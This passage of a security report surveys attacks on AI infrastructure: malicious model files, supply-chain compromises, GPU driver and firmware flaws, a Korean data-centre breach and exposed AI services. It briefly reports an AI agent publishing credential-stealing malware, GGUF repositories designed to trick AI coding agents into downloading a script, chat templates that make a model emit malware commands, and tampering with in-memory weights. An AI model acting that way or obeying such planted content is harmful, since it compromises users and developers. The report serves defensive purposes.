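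File scanners search for dangerous instructions without loading the file. They are easy to add to an existing pipeline, but attackers have repeatedly got past them. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged. The files used an unusual form of compression and were deliberately broken after the malicious instructions. The scanner failed on the damaged file, while Python ran everything up to the damage. Later that year, JFrog, another security company, reported three flaws in Picklescan, a widely used scanner. One let a file with a misleading extension escape detection. Such tricks will always be possible when a scanner and a loader interpret the same file differently, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a pickle file is safe.

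Models that avoid pickle can still include executable code. Some models on Hugging Face include Python code that runs if the user permits it. On November 24, 2026, JFrog found an AI agent publishing a fake model that used this feature to steal credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face showed no warning for another model from the same account, which contained no weights. The site disabled all the repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

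That same week, a researcher with the malspark project scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. Two had a Windows program attached after the weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Their chat template, a small script that arranges each prompt, made the model begin its replies with a command to unpack and run the program. The other three were designed to trick AI coding agents into downloading a script.

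Unlike an incident report, a scan of a whole site can show how common malicious repositories are. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, so malspark found about one malicious repository in 45,000. The true rate may be higher, since a scan finds only the tricks it is designed to detect. Not all of the 2,428 downloads caused infections, because copies of the two Windows models downloaded before November 26 lacked the command that started the program, and the program would not run on the Linux servers in a typical GPU cluster.

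Programs also use pickle to send messages to each other. In November 2025, the security company Oligo reported that the same unsafe pattern had been copied across several inference servers. The servers unpickled any message they received, so anyone able to send them one could run code on them. Oligo first found the pattern in Meta's Llama Stack, then in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. SGLang's code included a comment that it was adapted from vLLM. Teams that chose different products for safety could therefore have had the same flaw. The remedy is to use a plain data format for messages and accept them only from authenticated machines.

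### What NIST's development framework asks for

NIST's general guidance on these problems is the Secure Software Development Framework, SP 800-218 (2022). It describes practices in four groups:

- Prepare the organization, for example by assigning security roles and separating development environments from one another.
- Protect the software by controlling access to code and giving users a way to verify releases.
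- Produce well-secured software, which includes reviewing code and checking components from outside.
- Respond to vulnerabilities by finding them, fixing them and looking for their underlying causes.

SP 800-218A (2024) adapts the framework to generative AI and other powerful general-purpose models. It recommends that developers protect weights and training data from unauthorized access and changes, and verify the origin and integrity of any model they acquire. For weights, it suggests measures such as encryption, digital signatures and requiring more than one person to authorize access. It also adds a practice to the framework, which is to check data for signs of poisoning and other problems before training. It covers developing a model but not running the finished system.

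All four package attacks involved failures that the framework addresses, especially poor protection of the build environment and its credentials. But the framework describes outcomes and leaves the choice of tools to the developer. LiteLLM could have reported good progress on most of these practices in early October, while the master key from May still worked. An assessor would have had to check whether each exposed key still worked.

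### How the main practices work

**Pinned and hashed dependencies.** A pin restricts the installer to one exact version of a package. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. A lock file lists every package the project needs, including the dependencies of its dependencies, with a version and hash for each. The installer computes the hash of each download and stops if it doesn't match the one in the lock file.

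PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs in March were unpinned and fetched the latest version. Pinning only the version number offers limited protection. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen token could add a new file to a years-old release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026). Labels are weaker still because their owner can point them to different content. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the attackers redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's GitHub Actions component. In October, LiteLLM's container labels, including "latest," pointed to malicious images. Checking a hash would have exposed the change in each case.

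A lock file cannot help if the developer creates it during an attack, since it then records the malware's hash. PyPI therefore also recommends a dependency cooldown, which ignores package versions less than about three days old. This would have kept out the malicious versions of Ultralytics and LiteLLM, but perhaps not torchtriton, which stayed up for five days. Cooldowns also delay urgent fixes unless the team makes an exception for them, and they depend on someone else finding the malware first. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about the March release, which might have stayed up longer if they had all been using cooldowns.

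An isolated build service creates a new machine for each build, gives it the approved source and packages, and deletes it afterward. Steps such as testing and scanning run on other machines that don't have publishing credentials. Isolation limits what a compromised component can reach, but the build will still package any malicious code in its source.

PyPI's Trusted Publishing lets a project register the build process that may publish it. When that process runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity. PyPI checks the statement and issues a token that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent token to steal. The October attacker did not need to steal a publishing token because they controlled the release process itself.

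**Code review** requires a second person to read and approve each change before it enters the main code, and the hosting site refuses changes without that approval. This control worked at LiteLLM until the attacker overrode it with the owner's token. Projects that rely on review need to keep owner accounts out of everyday use and send an alert when anyone changes the approval rules.

**Build provenance.** Provenance is a record of how a file was made, including the source code and build system used. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an open standard, defines three levels for it. Level 1 requires the record to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key. The user's software compares the record with the expected source and builder.

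Provenance records helped PyPI investigate the Ultralytics attack. They showed that the first malicious versions had come through the project's normal build process, which narrowed the search to the source code and the build. The later versions had no record, a clear sign that someone had bypassed the process. In October, by contrast, LiteLLM's real release process followed instructions to fetch code from the attacker's repository. A provenance record could have revealed this only if it listed that repository and the user's software compared it with the right one.

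**Model signing.** The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool computes a hash for every file in a model, then signs the list of hashes with a private key or with a temporary certificate tied to the signer's identity. To verify the model, a user recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but the signer may have approved harmful files.

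After its signed October release, LiteLLM switched to temporary certificates in November, according to its list of incident reports (LiteLLM, 2026). This leaves no stored signing key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the whole release process could still sign malware.

### From code commit to signed checkpoint

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model on its own documents, meaning that it continues the model's training on a smaller, specialized dataset. It rents a few GPU servers and intends to put the result into service. The job could pass through eight checks:

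| Step | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher submits training code | A colleague reviews it before it enters the main branch | A subtle flaw, or an attacker using both people's accounts |
| The build service fetches packages | Hashes match the lock file, and new versions have waited three days | Malware already in the locked version |
| The service builds a container image | A clean machine builds it, and the service signs a provenance record | Malicious code in the approved source |
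| The team downloads the base model | Files are safetensors, carry the expected signature and need no custom code | Weights that someone trained to misbehave |
| The job reads the documents | The dataset's hash matches the approved version | Documents altered before approval |
| The scheduler starts the job | The image has the expected provenance, and the job receives temporary access to its own files | An intruder who controls the scheduler, or who escapes from a container |
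| The job saves a checkpoint | A separate service hashes and signs the files, recording the code, data and job behind them | Changes to the weights in memory before saving |
| An inference server loads the final model | The signature, signer and model version match the release order | A harmful model that passed every earlier check |

The signing service should run on a separate machine, because malware in the training job could otherwise sign any file. Even then, a signature shows only that a file came from a particular job, not that the job trained the model properly, so the company still has to test the model's behavior before release.

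Each check also depends on someone acting on a failure. If a package's hash doesn't match, a hurried engineer can regenerate the lock file, which approves the changed package without review. The build service should refuse a new lock file until a second person has looked at what changed.

Hashing checkpoints takes little computing time, and staff time is the larger burden. If one processor core hashes about a gigabyte per second, a server on the much larger Solar Open run would need about 20 seconds to hash its share of a checkpoint. That is a quarter of a percent of the time between saves, and the hashing can often run while training continues.

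### The cost to research

Researchers constantly change their code and packages, so they have good reason to object to these checks. Some need a nightly build to support a new chip. Waiting for a colleague to review each small experiment could take longer than the experiment itself, and a three-day cooldown would block a new release when it is most interesting. People under this pressure tend to find ways around the rules.

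The usual approach is to keep separate environments for experiments and production. Researchers can install what they like in the experimental environment, but they have no access there to production weights, customer data or release credentials. Every check applies in production. Work moves to production as source code, which the build service rebuilds from approved packages. Nobody copies containers or checkpoints across, because they could contain hidden malware. SP 800-218 likewise recommends that developers separate and protect each of their environments.

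The division suits a company that fine-tunes other people's models better than a laboratory that develops its own. A laboratory's experiments may need the newest weights, and its experimental code is also a target. Such a laboratory probably needs a middle environment where researchers can use sensitive weights with packages that have passed the checks, and test other packages on small or public models.

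The separation also has to cover credentials. In October, the attacker got into LiteLLM through an experimental platform, the kind of project a company might reasonably exempt from its strictest rules. It was dangerous because someone had connected it to GitHub with the owner's token, which could change the production release process.

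## Vulnerability reports and breaches: evidence on hardening GPU servers

Many of the checks on packages and checkpoints run on the same servers as the training job, so an attacker who controls a server can skip them or fake their results. Defenders learn about such attacks mostly from vulnerability reports. When someone finds a flaw in a product, the manufacturer usually publishes a fix with a short description, a severity score from 0 to 10 and a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number that identifies the flaw. Companies rarely report break-ins to GPU servers, but one in South Korea did in December 2026.

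### The layers of a GPU server

A GPU server runs several layers of software and firmware. In the table, "host" means the operating system that runs the containers.

| Layer, from the bottom up | What it does | What an attacker who controls it can do |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Controls the server remotely | Restart the server, replace its firmware or start a different operating system |
| Boot firmware | Starts the main processor and loads the operating system | Change the operating system before it starts, and stay in place after a reinstallation |
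| GPU and network card firmware | Runs the small processors inside these devices | Potentially read or alter weights on the GPU, or traffic through the network card |
| Hypervisor | Divides one physical server into several virtual machines | Read and change the memory and disks of every virtual machine on the server |
| Kernel | Forms the core of an operating system and decides what each program may do | Control every program and container under that operating system |
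| GPU driver | Passes programs' requests to the GPU, mostly from inside the kernel | Usually the same as with the kernel |
| Container toolkit | Connects a container to the GPU as the container starts | Usually gain administrator rights on the host |
| Container | Runs the user's program | Use that job's data, weights and credentials |

Software in each layer relies on the layers beneath it. A malware scanner inside a virtual machine, for example, can inspect only what the hypervisor exposes to it. Anyone who can submit a job already controls a container, so attackers often start in that top layer and look for a flaw that gives them access to the layer below.

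Oracle's tenants rent whole servers, which have fewer layers, so they control the kernel and the GPU driver from the start. Firmware matters most on these servers because the next tenant uses the same firmware.

### The breach at South Korea's National AI Data Center

NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, runs the country's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. About 200 institutions and businesses use the center, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026). On December 6, 2026, NHN Cloud disclosed that an intruder had entered its cloud service there and installed malware.

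*NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* (이, 2026) reports, citing the company's notice, that the first attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on November 29. The attacker used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to break into a container. NHN Cloud later found signs that some customers' virtual servers, all on a breached hypervisor, had communicated with outside systems. It has not confirmed any leak of personal data.

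The company blocked the attacker's addresses, isolated the servers used in the attack and notified the Korea Internet and Security Agency. It also disabled the programming interface of a compromised management tool and revoked access rights that it believed had leaked, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026), which summarizes a BleepingComputer report.

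KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* notes that nobody has published the CVE number, the driver version, the name of the malware or the number of affected customers. NHN Cloud has not explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. Faisal reports a company statement that the breach exposed the content of services on the affected servers, but the other three accounts don't mention it. NHN Cloud's statement about personal data does not establish what happened to model weights and training data, which an intruder in control of a hypervisor could read from memory.

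The published sequence is puzzling because a driver flaw normally helps someone escape a container they already have access to, and would not usually give an outsider that initial access. The attacker may have started as a customer, or with a customer's stolen login. The attacker could then have found credentials for the management tool in the container and used them to reach the hypervisors without exploiting the driver again. If so, patching the driver would have closed only part of the route.

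NVIDIA published five high-severity driver flaws on September 30, sixty days before the first attempt, but nobody has said whether the attacker used any of them. If the attacker did, faster patching might have prevented the breach, but only better isolation would have helped against a flaw unknown to NVIDIA.

NHN Cloud reported few traces, one of which was outbound traffic. KBY Technologies recommends letting GPU servers contact only the addresses their work requires. This takes some setup time, since a rule that blocks everything by default can also break the name lookups that jobs depend on.

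### Why containers are a weak boundary between tenants

All the containers on a host share one kernel, which isolates them by limiting the files, processes and devices each can use. A web application needs little from the kernel, so an operator can block most kinds of request to it. But a GPU program has to send requests to the GPU driver, which is large and complicated, and blocking those would make the GPU useless.

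The security company Quarkslab found two bugs in the open-source kernel modules of NVIDIA's Linux driver that any unprivileged local program could trigger. Its proof-of-concept exploit could read and write kernel memory, which is normally enough to take over the host. Containers with GPU access usually use the same driver, so container isolation offers little protection against this kind of bug.

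NVIDIA regularly discloses other driver flaws. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes CVE-2025-33219, an arithmetic error in the Linux kernel module that could let an attacker run code with higher privileges. The flaw affected four branches of the driver, which are parallel versions NVIDIA maintains for different customers.

Attackers can also reach the host through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Before a container starts, the toolkit adds the GPU and the driver's libraries to it, which requires administrator rights on the host. A tenant may have supplied the container image, and if the toolkit relies on something in that image without checking it properly, the tenant can use the toolkit's privileges to attack the host.

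In September 2024, Wiz reported CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit checked part of a container image and used it a moment later, and a malicious image could change what the toolkit found between the check and the use. The container could then gain access to the host's files. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and the company disclosed the remaining problem in February 2025 as CVE-2025-23359.

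CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit's hooks, small programs that prepare a container to run. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025) gives its severity score as 9.0. The affected hook ran with the host's privileges but accepted some settings from the container image, so whoever wrote the image could influence which code the hook ran. According to the security site BeyondMachines, operators who could not update immediately could disable the hook, and there was no sign at the time of attackers using the flaw.

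To exploit either toolkit flaw, an attacker only needed the host to start a malicious image. Cloud services that run customers' containers routinely start images supplied by customers. A company with its own cluster is safer, but it could still start a malicious image by accident if someone had tampered with an image from an outside source, as happened with LiteLLM's container images in October.

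A virtual machine is a stronger boundary because each one has its own kernel and, usually, its own GPU driver. A tenant who exploits the driver takes over only their own virtual machine and needs another flaw to reach the hypervisor. eSecurity Planet describes one such flaw, CVE-2025-33220, which could let a malicious virtual machine compromise the hypervisor through NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, the software that divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines. An operator who assigns whole GPUs to each virtual machine doesn't need the Virtual GPU Manager and so avoids its flaws, but loses the income from renting out parts of a GPU.

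### Flaws in firmware and management controllers

In March 2025, Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC software that AMI supplies to many server makers. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, received the maximum severity score of 10. Anyone who could connect to a vulnerable BMC's remote management interface could bypass the login and take control of the server. The models that Eclypsium confirmed as vulnerable include HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight NVIDIA GPUs.

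In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. The listing is good evidence that someone exploited the flaw, but it does not identify the victims or show whether any ran AI clusters. AMI had released a fix in March, but each server maker then had to build it into its own firmware, and each owner had to install the update. An isolated management network would have kept most attackers away from vulnerable BMCs in the meantime.

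Eclypsium warns that attackers could use flaws in the baseboard management controller (BMC) to install a lasting backdoor in NVIDIA's DGX servers and then control their software, models and training data. Eclypsium sells protection, so it has a reason to stress the worst case, but the risk of lasting infection is real. In 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malware it found in the management controllers of HPE servers. The malware blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded, and it repeatedly wiped the servers' disks.

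NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper boards have their own management controller, separate from the server's BMC. GBHackers' *NVIDIA Issues Warning About Severe Security Flaws Enabling Code Attacks* (2025) describes February 2025 firmware fixes for this controller. The more serious flaw, CVE-2024-0114, scored 8.1 and could let an attacker who already controlled the BMC take over the GPU board's controller as well. An owner who updated only the server's BMC would have left the GPU board's controller vulnerable.

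Signature checks on firmware can also fail. In September 2025, Binarly, another firmware security company, reported two flaws in the BMCs of Supermicro, a major maker of AI servers. They let an attacker with administrator access to the BMC install altered firmware that passed the signature check. One flaw allowed attackers to bypass a fix that Supermicro had released that January.

### Changing a model's answers from below

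An attacker with this much control could change the weights as well as steal them. In October 2026, Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated how to change them. According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), the work showed that compromised infrastructure can affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it.

The attack exploits the time between checking a model and using it. A server can verify a model's signature as it loads the files, but the weights and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) then sit in the memory of the server or its GPUs. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a "sufficiently privileged component" can change them there. The signed files on disk stay the same, so checking them again does not detect the change.

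In one example, the researchers altered the model's weights. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, describes subtler possible attacks from the same report, such as biasing a model toward "selecting an unsafe dependency" when it writes code. The real target could then be a company that used the model to write software. According to Geller, the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers, although Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, presents the finding as an attack on hardware.

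Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Eclypsium sells hardware and firmware checks to AI cloud providers, and NVIDIA sells systems that verify and protect GPU servers. But NVIDIA had little reason to exaggerate weaknesses in servers that use its own chips. The basic claim is also hard to dispute, since software that can write to a model's memory can change the model.

The attacker in the demonstration already has high privileges, so it provides little evidence of how hard those privileges are to get. NHN Cloud's breach suggests that a capable intruder can reach the necessary layer, but nobody has reported that the intruder changed a model.

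Defenders can send a fixed set of test questions to each server from another machine and compare the answers. This takes little computing time and would probably catch crude changes, but it could easily miss a change that affects only one kind of code. Regularly restarting a server from verified files removes changes that exist only in memory. However, each restart briefly interrupts service, and malware in the host or firmware could make the changes again.

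### What a vulnerability report leaves out

A vulnerability report with a working demonstration is strong evidence that a flaw exists. It usually lists the affected versions, so an operator can check whether a server is vulnerable. It does not show how often attackers use the flaw.

The GCVE (2025) vulnerability database entry for CVE-2025-23284, a flaw that could let a malicious virtual machine attack the hypervisor through the Virtual GPU Manager, lists its exploitation as "none." Readers could easily mistake this for evidence that the flaw has never been exploited. CISA recorded the assessment on August 5, 2025, three days after publication, and the assessment kept that date when the database updated the entry the following February. Attackers may never have used the flaw, or they may have used it later without anyone reporting it.

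Severity scores can also mislead GPU operators. CVE-2025-33219, the driver flaw with the arithmetic error, scored 7.8, well below the toolkit flaw's 9.0, partly because an attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. That is an obstacle on an office laptop, but on a public GPU cloud anyone can rent this access by the hour. A provider with several tenants per server should treat a driver flaw as more urgent than its score suggests.

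There are so many vulnerability reports that operators have to choose what to patch first. GCVE's scorecard for NVIDIA lists 326 vulnerability records in 180 days, or nearly two a day across all the company's products. A high count may reflect careful searching as much as poor security, so it isn't a good way to compare manufacturers. CISA's list of exploited flaws is a better guide to urgency, although it includes only flaws that someone has noticed being exploited.

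### Hardening steps and their costs

GPU drivers are the most urgent software to patch on shared servers and among the most disruptive to update. Administrators can fix some kernel flaws while the system runs, but replacing the GPU driver means stopping every program that uses the GPU. On a cluster with many small jobs, the scheduler can stop sending work to a server, wait for its current jobs to finish, and return it to service after the update. This causes some idle time on one server at a time.

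A job that occupies the whole cluster needs a different patching plan. Lablup's cluster had 63 servers for a job that used 60, so its operators could have patched the three spare servers and swapped them in at a checkpoint. Replacing all 60 would take 20 restarts and, at about 250 GPU-hours per reload, use 5,000 GPU-hours. Stopping the job once for an hour to patch everything would use about 730 GPU-hours, including the reload, or roughly 0.1% of the computing time in a 55-day run. Swapping makes more sense when a hardware failure has already forced a restart.

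Operators may worry more about a faulty update than about the lost time, because a new driver can slow or crash a job. NVIDIA reduces this risk by fixing old driver branches as well as new ones. Abinaya, of Cyber Security News, lists separate Linux fixes for four branches in one round of updates, so an operator could fix the flaws without moving to a new branch. The operator should still test the update on a few servers first, ideally with a short version of the real job.

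Signed firmware protects the layers below the operating system. The device installs a new version only if it has a valid signature from the manufacturer. It should also reject older versions, since those with known flaws still have valid signatures. These checks also mean that the owner must rely on the manufacturer to fix bugs and can't easily roll back an update that causes trouble. Most firmware updates require a restart, which operators can combine with driver patching.

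Measured boot helps when a signature check fails. As a server starts, each stage computes a hash of the next and records it in a protected chip before running it. The server then sends the signed record to another machine, which compares it with a list of approved values. This is a form of attestation, in which hardware provides signed proof of its identity and the software it is running. In a system that NVIDIA describes, a server receives the key to decrypt a model only after passing such a check. The check normally happens once at startup and doesn't slow down later requests.

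Keeping the approved list up to date takes more work. Every legitimate firmware or kernel update changes the hashes, and a server will fail the check until its entry is updated. In a cluster with several models of server and network card, someone has to maintain a separate set of values for each. Measured boot detects only changes made before or during startup, so it would miss an attack that altered the weights in memory later. It may not cover the BMC's firmware either, unless the server has a separate chip for that purpose.

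Minimal images leave out whatever a job or host does not need, such as compilers, remote login programs and unused network services. An intruder then has fewer tools, and administrators have less to patch. Every extra service is a possible target, including monitoring tools, as *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) shows. However, researchers lose debugging tools that they often need on the server where a fault occurs. Providing a separate debugging image on request solves most of this problem but adds another image to maintain. A minimal image also leaves the GPU driver exposed to attack, because the job still has to use it.

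Unprivileged containers run without administrator rights and can't open the host's files or most of its devices. Operators can also map the container's administrator account to an ordinary account on the host, so that an intruder who escapes has few rights there. Some GPU profiling tools and RDMA software need extra permissions, which engineers have to find and grant one by one. Giving the container full privileges is easier but removes most of the protection. Even a properly restricted container would not have stopped Quarkslab's attack, which needed no special rights, or attacks through the toolkit flaws, which used the toolkit's own rights.

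A separate virtual machine for each tenant, with the containers, toolkit and driver all inside it, deals with those cases better. Each virtual machine takes some memory, starts more slowly than a container and has its own kernel to patch. Engineers also have to configure direct access to the GPUs and fast network cards, or large jobs will slow down. These drawbacks may outweigh the benefits for a company whose users all trust one another, but a provider that rents GPUs to strangers has a much stronger case for using virtual machines.

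Malware reached the hypervisors beneath NHN Cloud customers' virtual servers, so providers that offer virtual servers also have to protect the hypervisor and the tools that manage it. That means keeping management credentials out of containers, limiting each tool to as few servers as possible, and sending an alert when a hypervisor runs an unfamiliar program. Virtual machines also don't prevent some attacks on the GPU itself, such as reading data left in its memory or using Rowhammer, which changes stored bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory.

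Finally, before giving a server to a new tenant, a provider should erase the disks and GPU memory, change the BMC's passwords, reinstall the firmware and operating system, and verify the result through attestation. Attestation matters because malware like iLOBleed can fake a successful firmware update. Ideally, a separate chip outside the tenant's control reinstalls the firmware and measures it. If the server still fails attestation, the provider should take it out of service and investigate.

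The share of server time lost to the full process depends on how long tenants stay. If it takes an hour, it adds about 0.6 percent to the length of a week's rental, but it would take up a third of the server's time if each tenant stayed for only two hours. Providers of short rentals can avoid much of this lost time by giving customers virtual machines without access to the firmware, and using the full process only for customers who rent whole servers.

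## Internet scans: databases, schedulers and dashboards left open

An attacker does not need a driver or firmware flaw if the operator has left a database, scheduler or monitoring page open to the internet without a login. Researchers can scan the internet for such services and estimate how common the mistake is, which they cannot do from vulnerability reports.

### How a scan works and where it goes wrong

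Every machine that is directly reachable over the internet has a public IP address, and each program that accepts connections listens on a numbered port at that address. The older address system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a scanner can try them all. A careful scan has four steps:

1. The scanner tries to connect to the port that a product normally uses.
2. If something answers, the scanner sends a request that the product would recognize and checks the reply.
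3. It makes a simple request, such as asking a database for a list of its collections, to see whether the service demands a login.
4. The researchers remove duplicates and count what remains.

Many scanners replace the third step with a guess based on the version number in the reply. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) notes that this method flags repaired servers that still report an old version and misses vulnerable ones that hide theirs. Version counts can be far off, as with a recent flaw in the vector database Chroma. The security company HiddenLayer found that 73 percent of the Chroma databases it could see online ran version 1.0.0 or later, the range that contains the flaw. But Hadrian, another security company, points out that the flaw affects only Chroma's Python server and not the default Rust server, so 73 percent is an upper limit on the share that is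 vulnerable.

Scans miss services on private networks, so a database that no scan finds may still be open to everyone in the company, including an intruder who is already inside the network. Scans also miss services on unusual ports unless they try every port, as the scanning company Censys does. Its study *Ollama Drama* looked for Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, and more than a quarter of the servers it found were not on the default port.

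The newer address system, IPv6, is far too large to search completely. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) covers routers and similar devices at the edge of IPv6 networks and reports only a few confirmed exposed language model services there. According to the paper, this does not show that such services are rare, since people seldom run them on routers.

Other errors push the count up. Some exposed servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) acknowledge in *ShadowRay 2.0* that their count of servers running the cluster software Ray includes honeypots. Other servers hold only test data. The security company UpGuard (2025) looked inside 406 open Chroma databases and found that most contained rudimentary experiments.

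Long scans also add together machines that were never online at the same time. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and Censys, tracked Ollama servers over 293 days and counted 175,108 hosts, but 36 percent of them appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts accounted for roughly three-quarters of the sightings. Home internet connections often change address, so some machines may have been counted several times.

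### What researchers have counted

| Service | Date | Method | Exposed | Share open without a login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma vector databases | April 2025 | UpGuard asked each one for its collections and their data | 1,170 | At least 35 percent |
| Ollama model servers | 293 days of scans | SentinelLABS and Censys combined repeated scans | 175,108 | Not measured |
| Ray clusters | November 2025 | Lumelsky and Elbaz used the search service Shodan | Over 200,000 | Not measured |
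| NVIDIA GPU monitoring pages | March to May 2026 | The security company Lava ran four scans, as Markovic reports | Over 2,000 servers | All |

The Chroma share is a minimum because UpGuard grouped empty databases with those that refused access. Some of the empty ones may also have required no login.

Scans have also found open Milvus, Qdrant and Weaviate databases, but no totals have been published. LeakIX describes a Qdrant database with more than a hundred pages of internal documents on uranium mining. The cloud security company Orca Security found medical records, facial recognition data and passwords in exposed vector databases. One held a company's support tickets, in which customers had shared their passwords, and Orca used those passwords to log in to the customers' accounts on other platforms. These cases don't show how many exposed databases hold sensitive data, and Orca sells a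 product that looks for such exposures.

Estimates of the number of exposed Ollama servers vary widely. *Ollama Drama* counted 10,600 that Censys could identify with high confidence. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* repeated a figure of more than 300,000 from the security company Cyera. Growth probably explains part of the gap, and different counting rules may explain much of the rest. For language model services as a whole, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) found 320,102 across 15 software frameworks.

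Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, so someone had to change a setting on each exposed server. About half the hosts that SentinelLABS saw could call outside tools, such as programs that run code or read files. Many of the hosts were on consumer internet connections, so the total is a poor measure of how many GPU clusters are exposed. But LeakIX found open Ollama servers with private fine-tuned models that had taken months of work.

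There is less evidence on experiment trackers and notebooks. An experiment tracker records the settings, results and files of training runs, and a notebook lets a researcher run code from a web page. LeakIX reports finding open servers for MLflow, a widely used tracker, that revealed whole training pipelines. It also reports finding Jupyter notebooks that "still routinely run without a password," but gives no totals for either. An open notebook is more dangerous than an open tracker because a visitor can usually run any code that its owner could.

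### GPU monitoring pages and CVE-2026-47483

NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reads each GPU's temperature, memory use, workload and errors, and publishes them on a web page for monitoring systems to collect. Lava found these pages open on more than 2,000 servers belonging to nearly 300 organizations. The pages listed over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million, including B300 and H200 chips built for large AI workloads. Because every GPU reports a unique ID, Lava could count GPUs rather than addresses, which makes this total more reliable than most. However, the count covers three months, so the GPUs may not all have been exposed at the same time.

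About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging pages. Anyone could crash the exporter by sending these pages enough simultaneous requests to use up its memory, leaving the operator unable to monitor the GPUs. Lava first blamed careless operators, then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's official, unmodified container. NVIDIA published the flaw on July 28, 2026 as CVE-2026-47483, with a severity score of 8.2, and Markovic reported Lava's findings in October. A later configuration file from the software supplier Chainguard leaves the debugging pages off by default and requires a login or encryption if the operator turns them on.

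The monitoring pages could help someone steal computing time by showing which servers have the best chips and when they are idle. Some of the exposed pages were on servers rented from Voltage Park, a GPU cloud provider, which confirmed that its customers had set up all 71 exporters that Lava found on its network. A provider can therefore secure its own systems and still host many that its customers have left open.

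AMD has disclosed a flaw in its equivalent tool that could let an outsider change a GPU's configuration without logging in. The flaw affects only one installation method. AMD argues that the practical risk is much lower in modern data centers because they typically enforce strict network controls. Lava's scan casts doubt on this, because hundreds of organizations had no such control in front of NVIDIA's tool.

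### The dispute over Ray

Ray is open-source software that runs Python programs across the machines of a cluster. Developers submit jobs through a web dashboard or a programming interface, and until November 2025 Ray had no built-in login for either. According to the *Security* page of Ray's documentation, the software "expects to run in a safe network environment and to act upon trusted code." The operator has to keep unauthorized users out and build a separate cluster for any job that needs isolation from the others.

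The security company Bishop Fox (2023) reported Ray's missing login as a vulnerability, which became CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, which develops Ray, fixed the four other bugs reported at about the same time but refused to classify this one as a vulnerability. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains that Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so anyone who can reach the dashboard can run code, and the security boundary has to be outside the cluster. Anyscale also feared that users would trust a built-in login too much and neglect network security, but it promised to add one as an extra layer.

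Critics accept that Ray works as designed, but object that many people do not deploy it as intended. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* argues that the dispute itself did harm. Most vulnerability scanners did not report the flaw because it was disputed, so many teams never heard of the risk. They also had no patched version to install. The US government's National Vulnerability Database still marks the flaw, *CVE-2023-48022*, as "Disputed".

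Oligo revealed the first known attack campaign in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. Attackers had taken over thousands of exposed Ray servers, where they mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords and data from running AI jobs. They needed only to submit jobs of their own, because Ray accepted jobs from anyone.

In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz, of Oligo, found a different group that may have been doing the same since September 2024. The group used Ray's scheduler to start malware on every machine in a cluster. To avoid notice, the attackers took only about 60 percent of the processors and hid their GPU use, so Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while a miner was using them. They also shut down rival groups' miners. When GitLab, a code-hosting site, removed the account that distributed their malware, they moved to GitHub within days.

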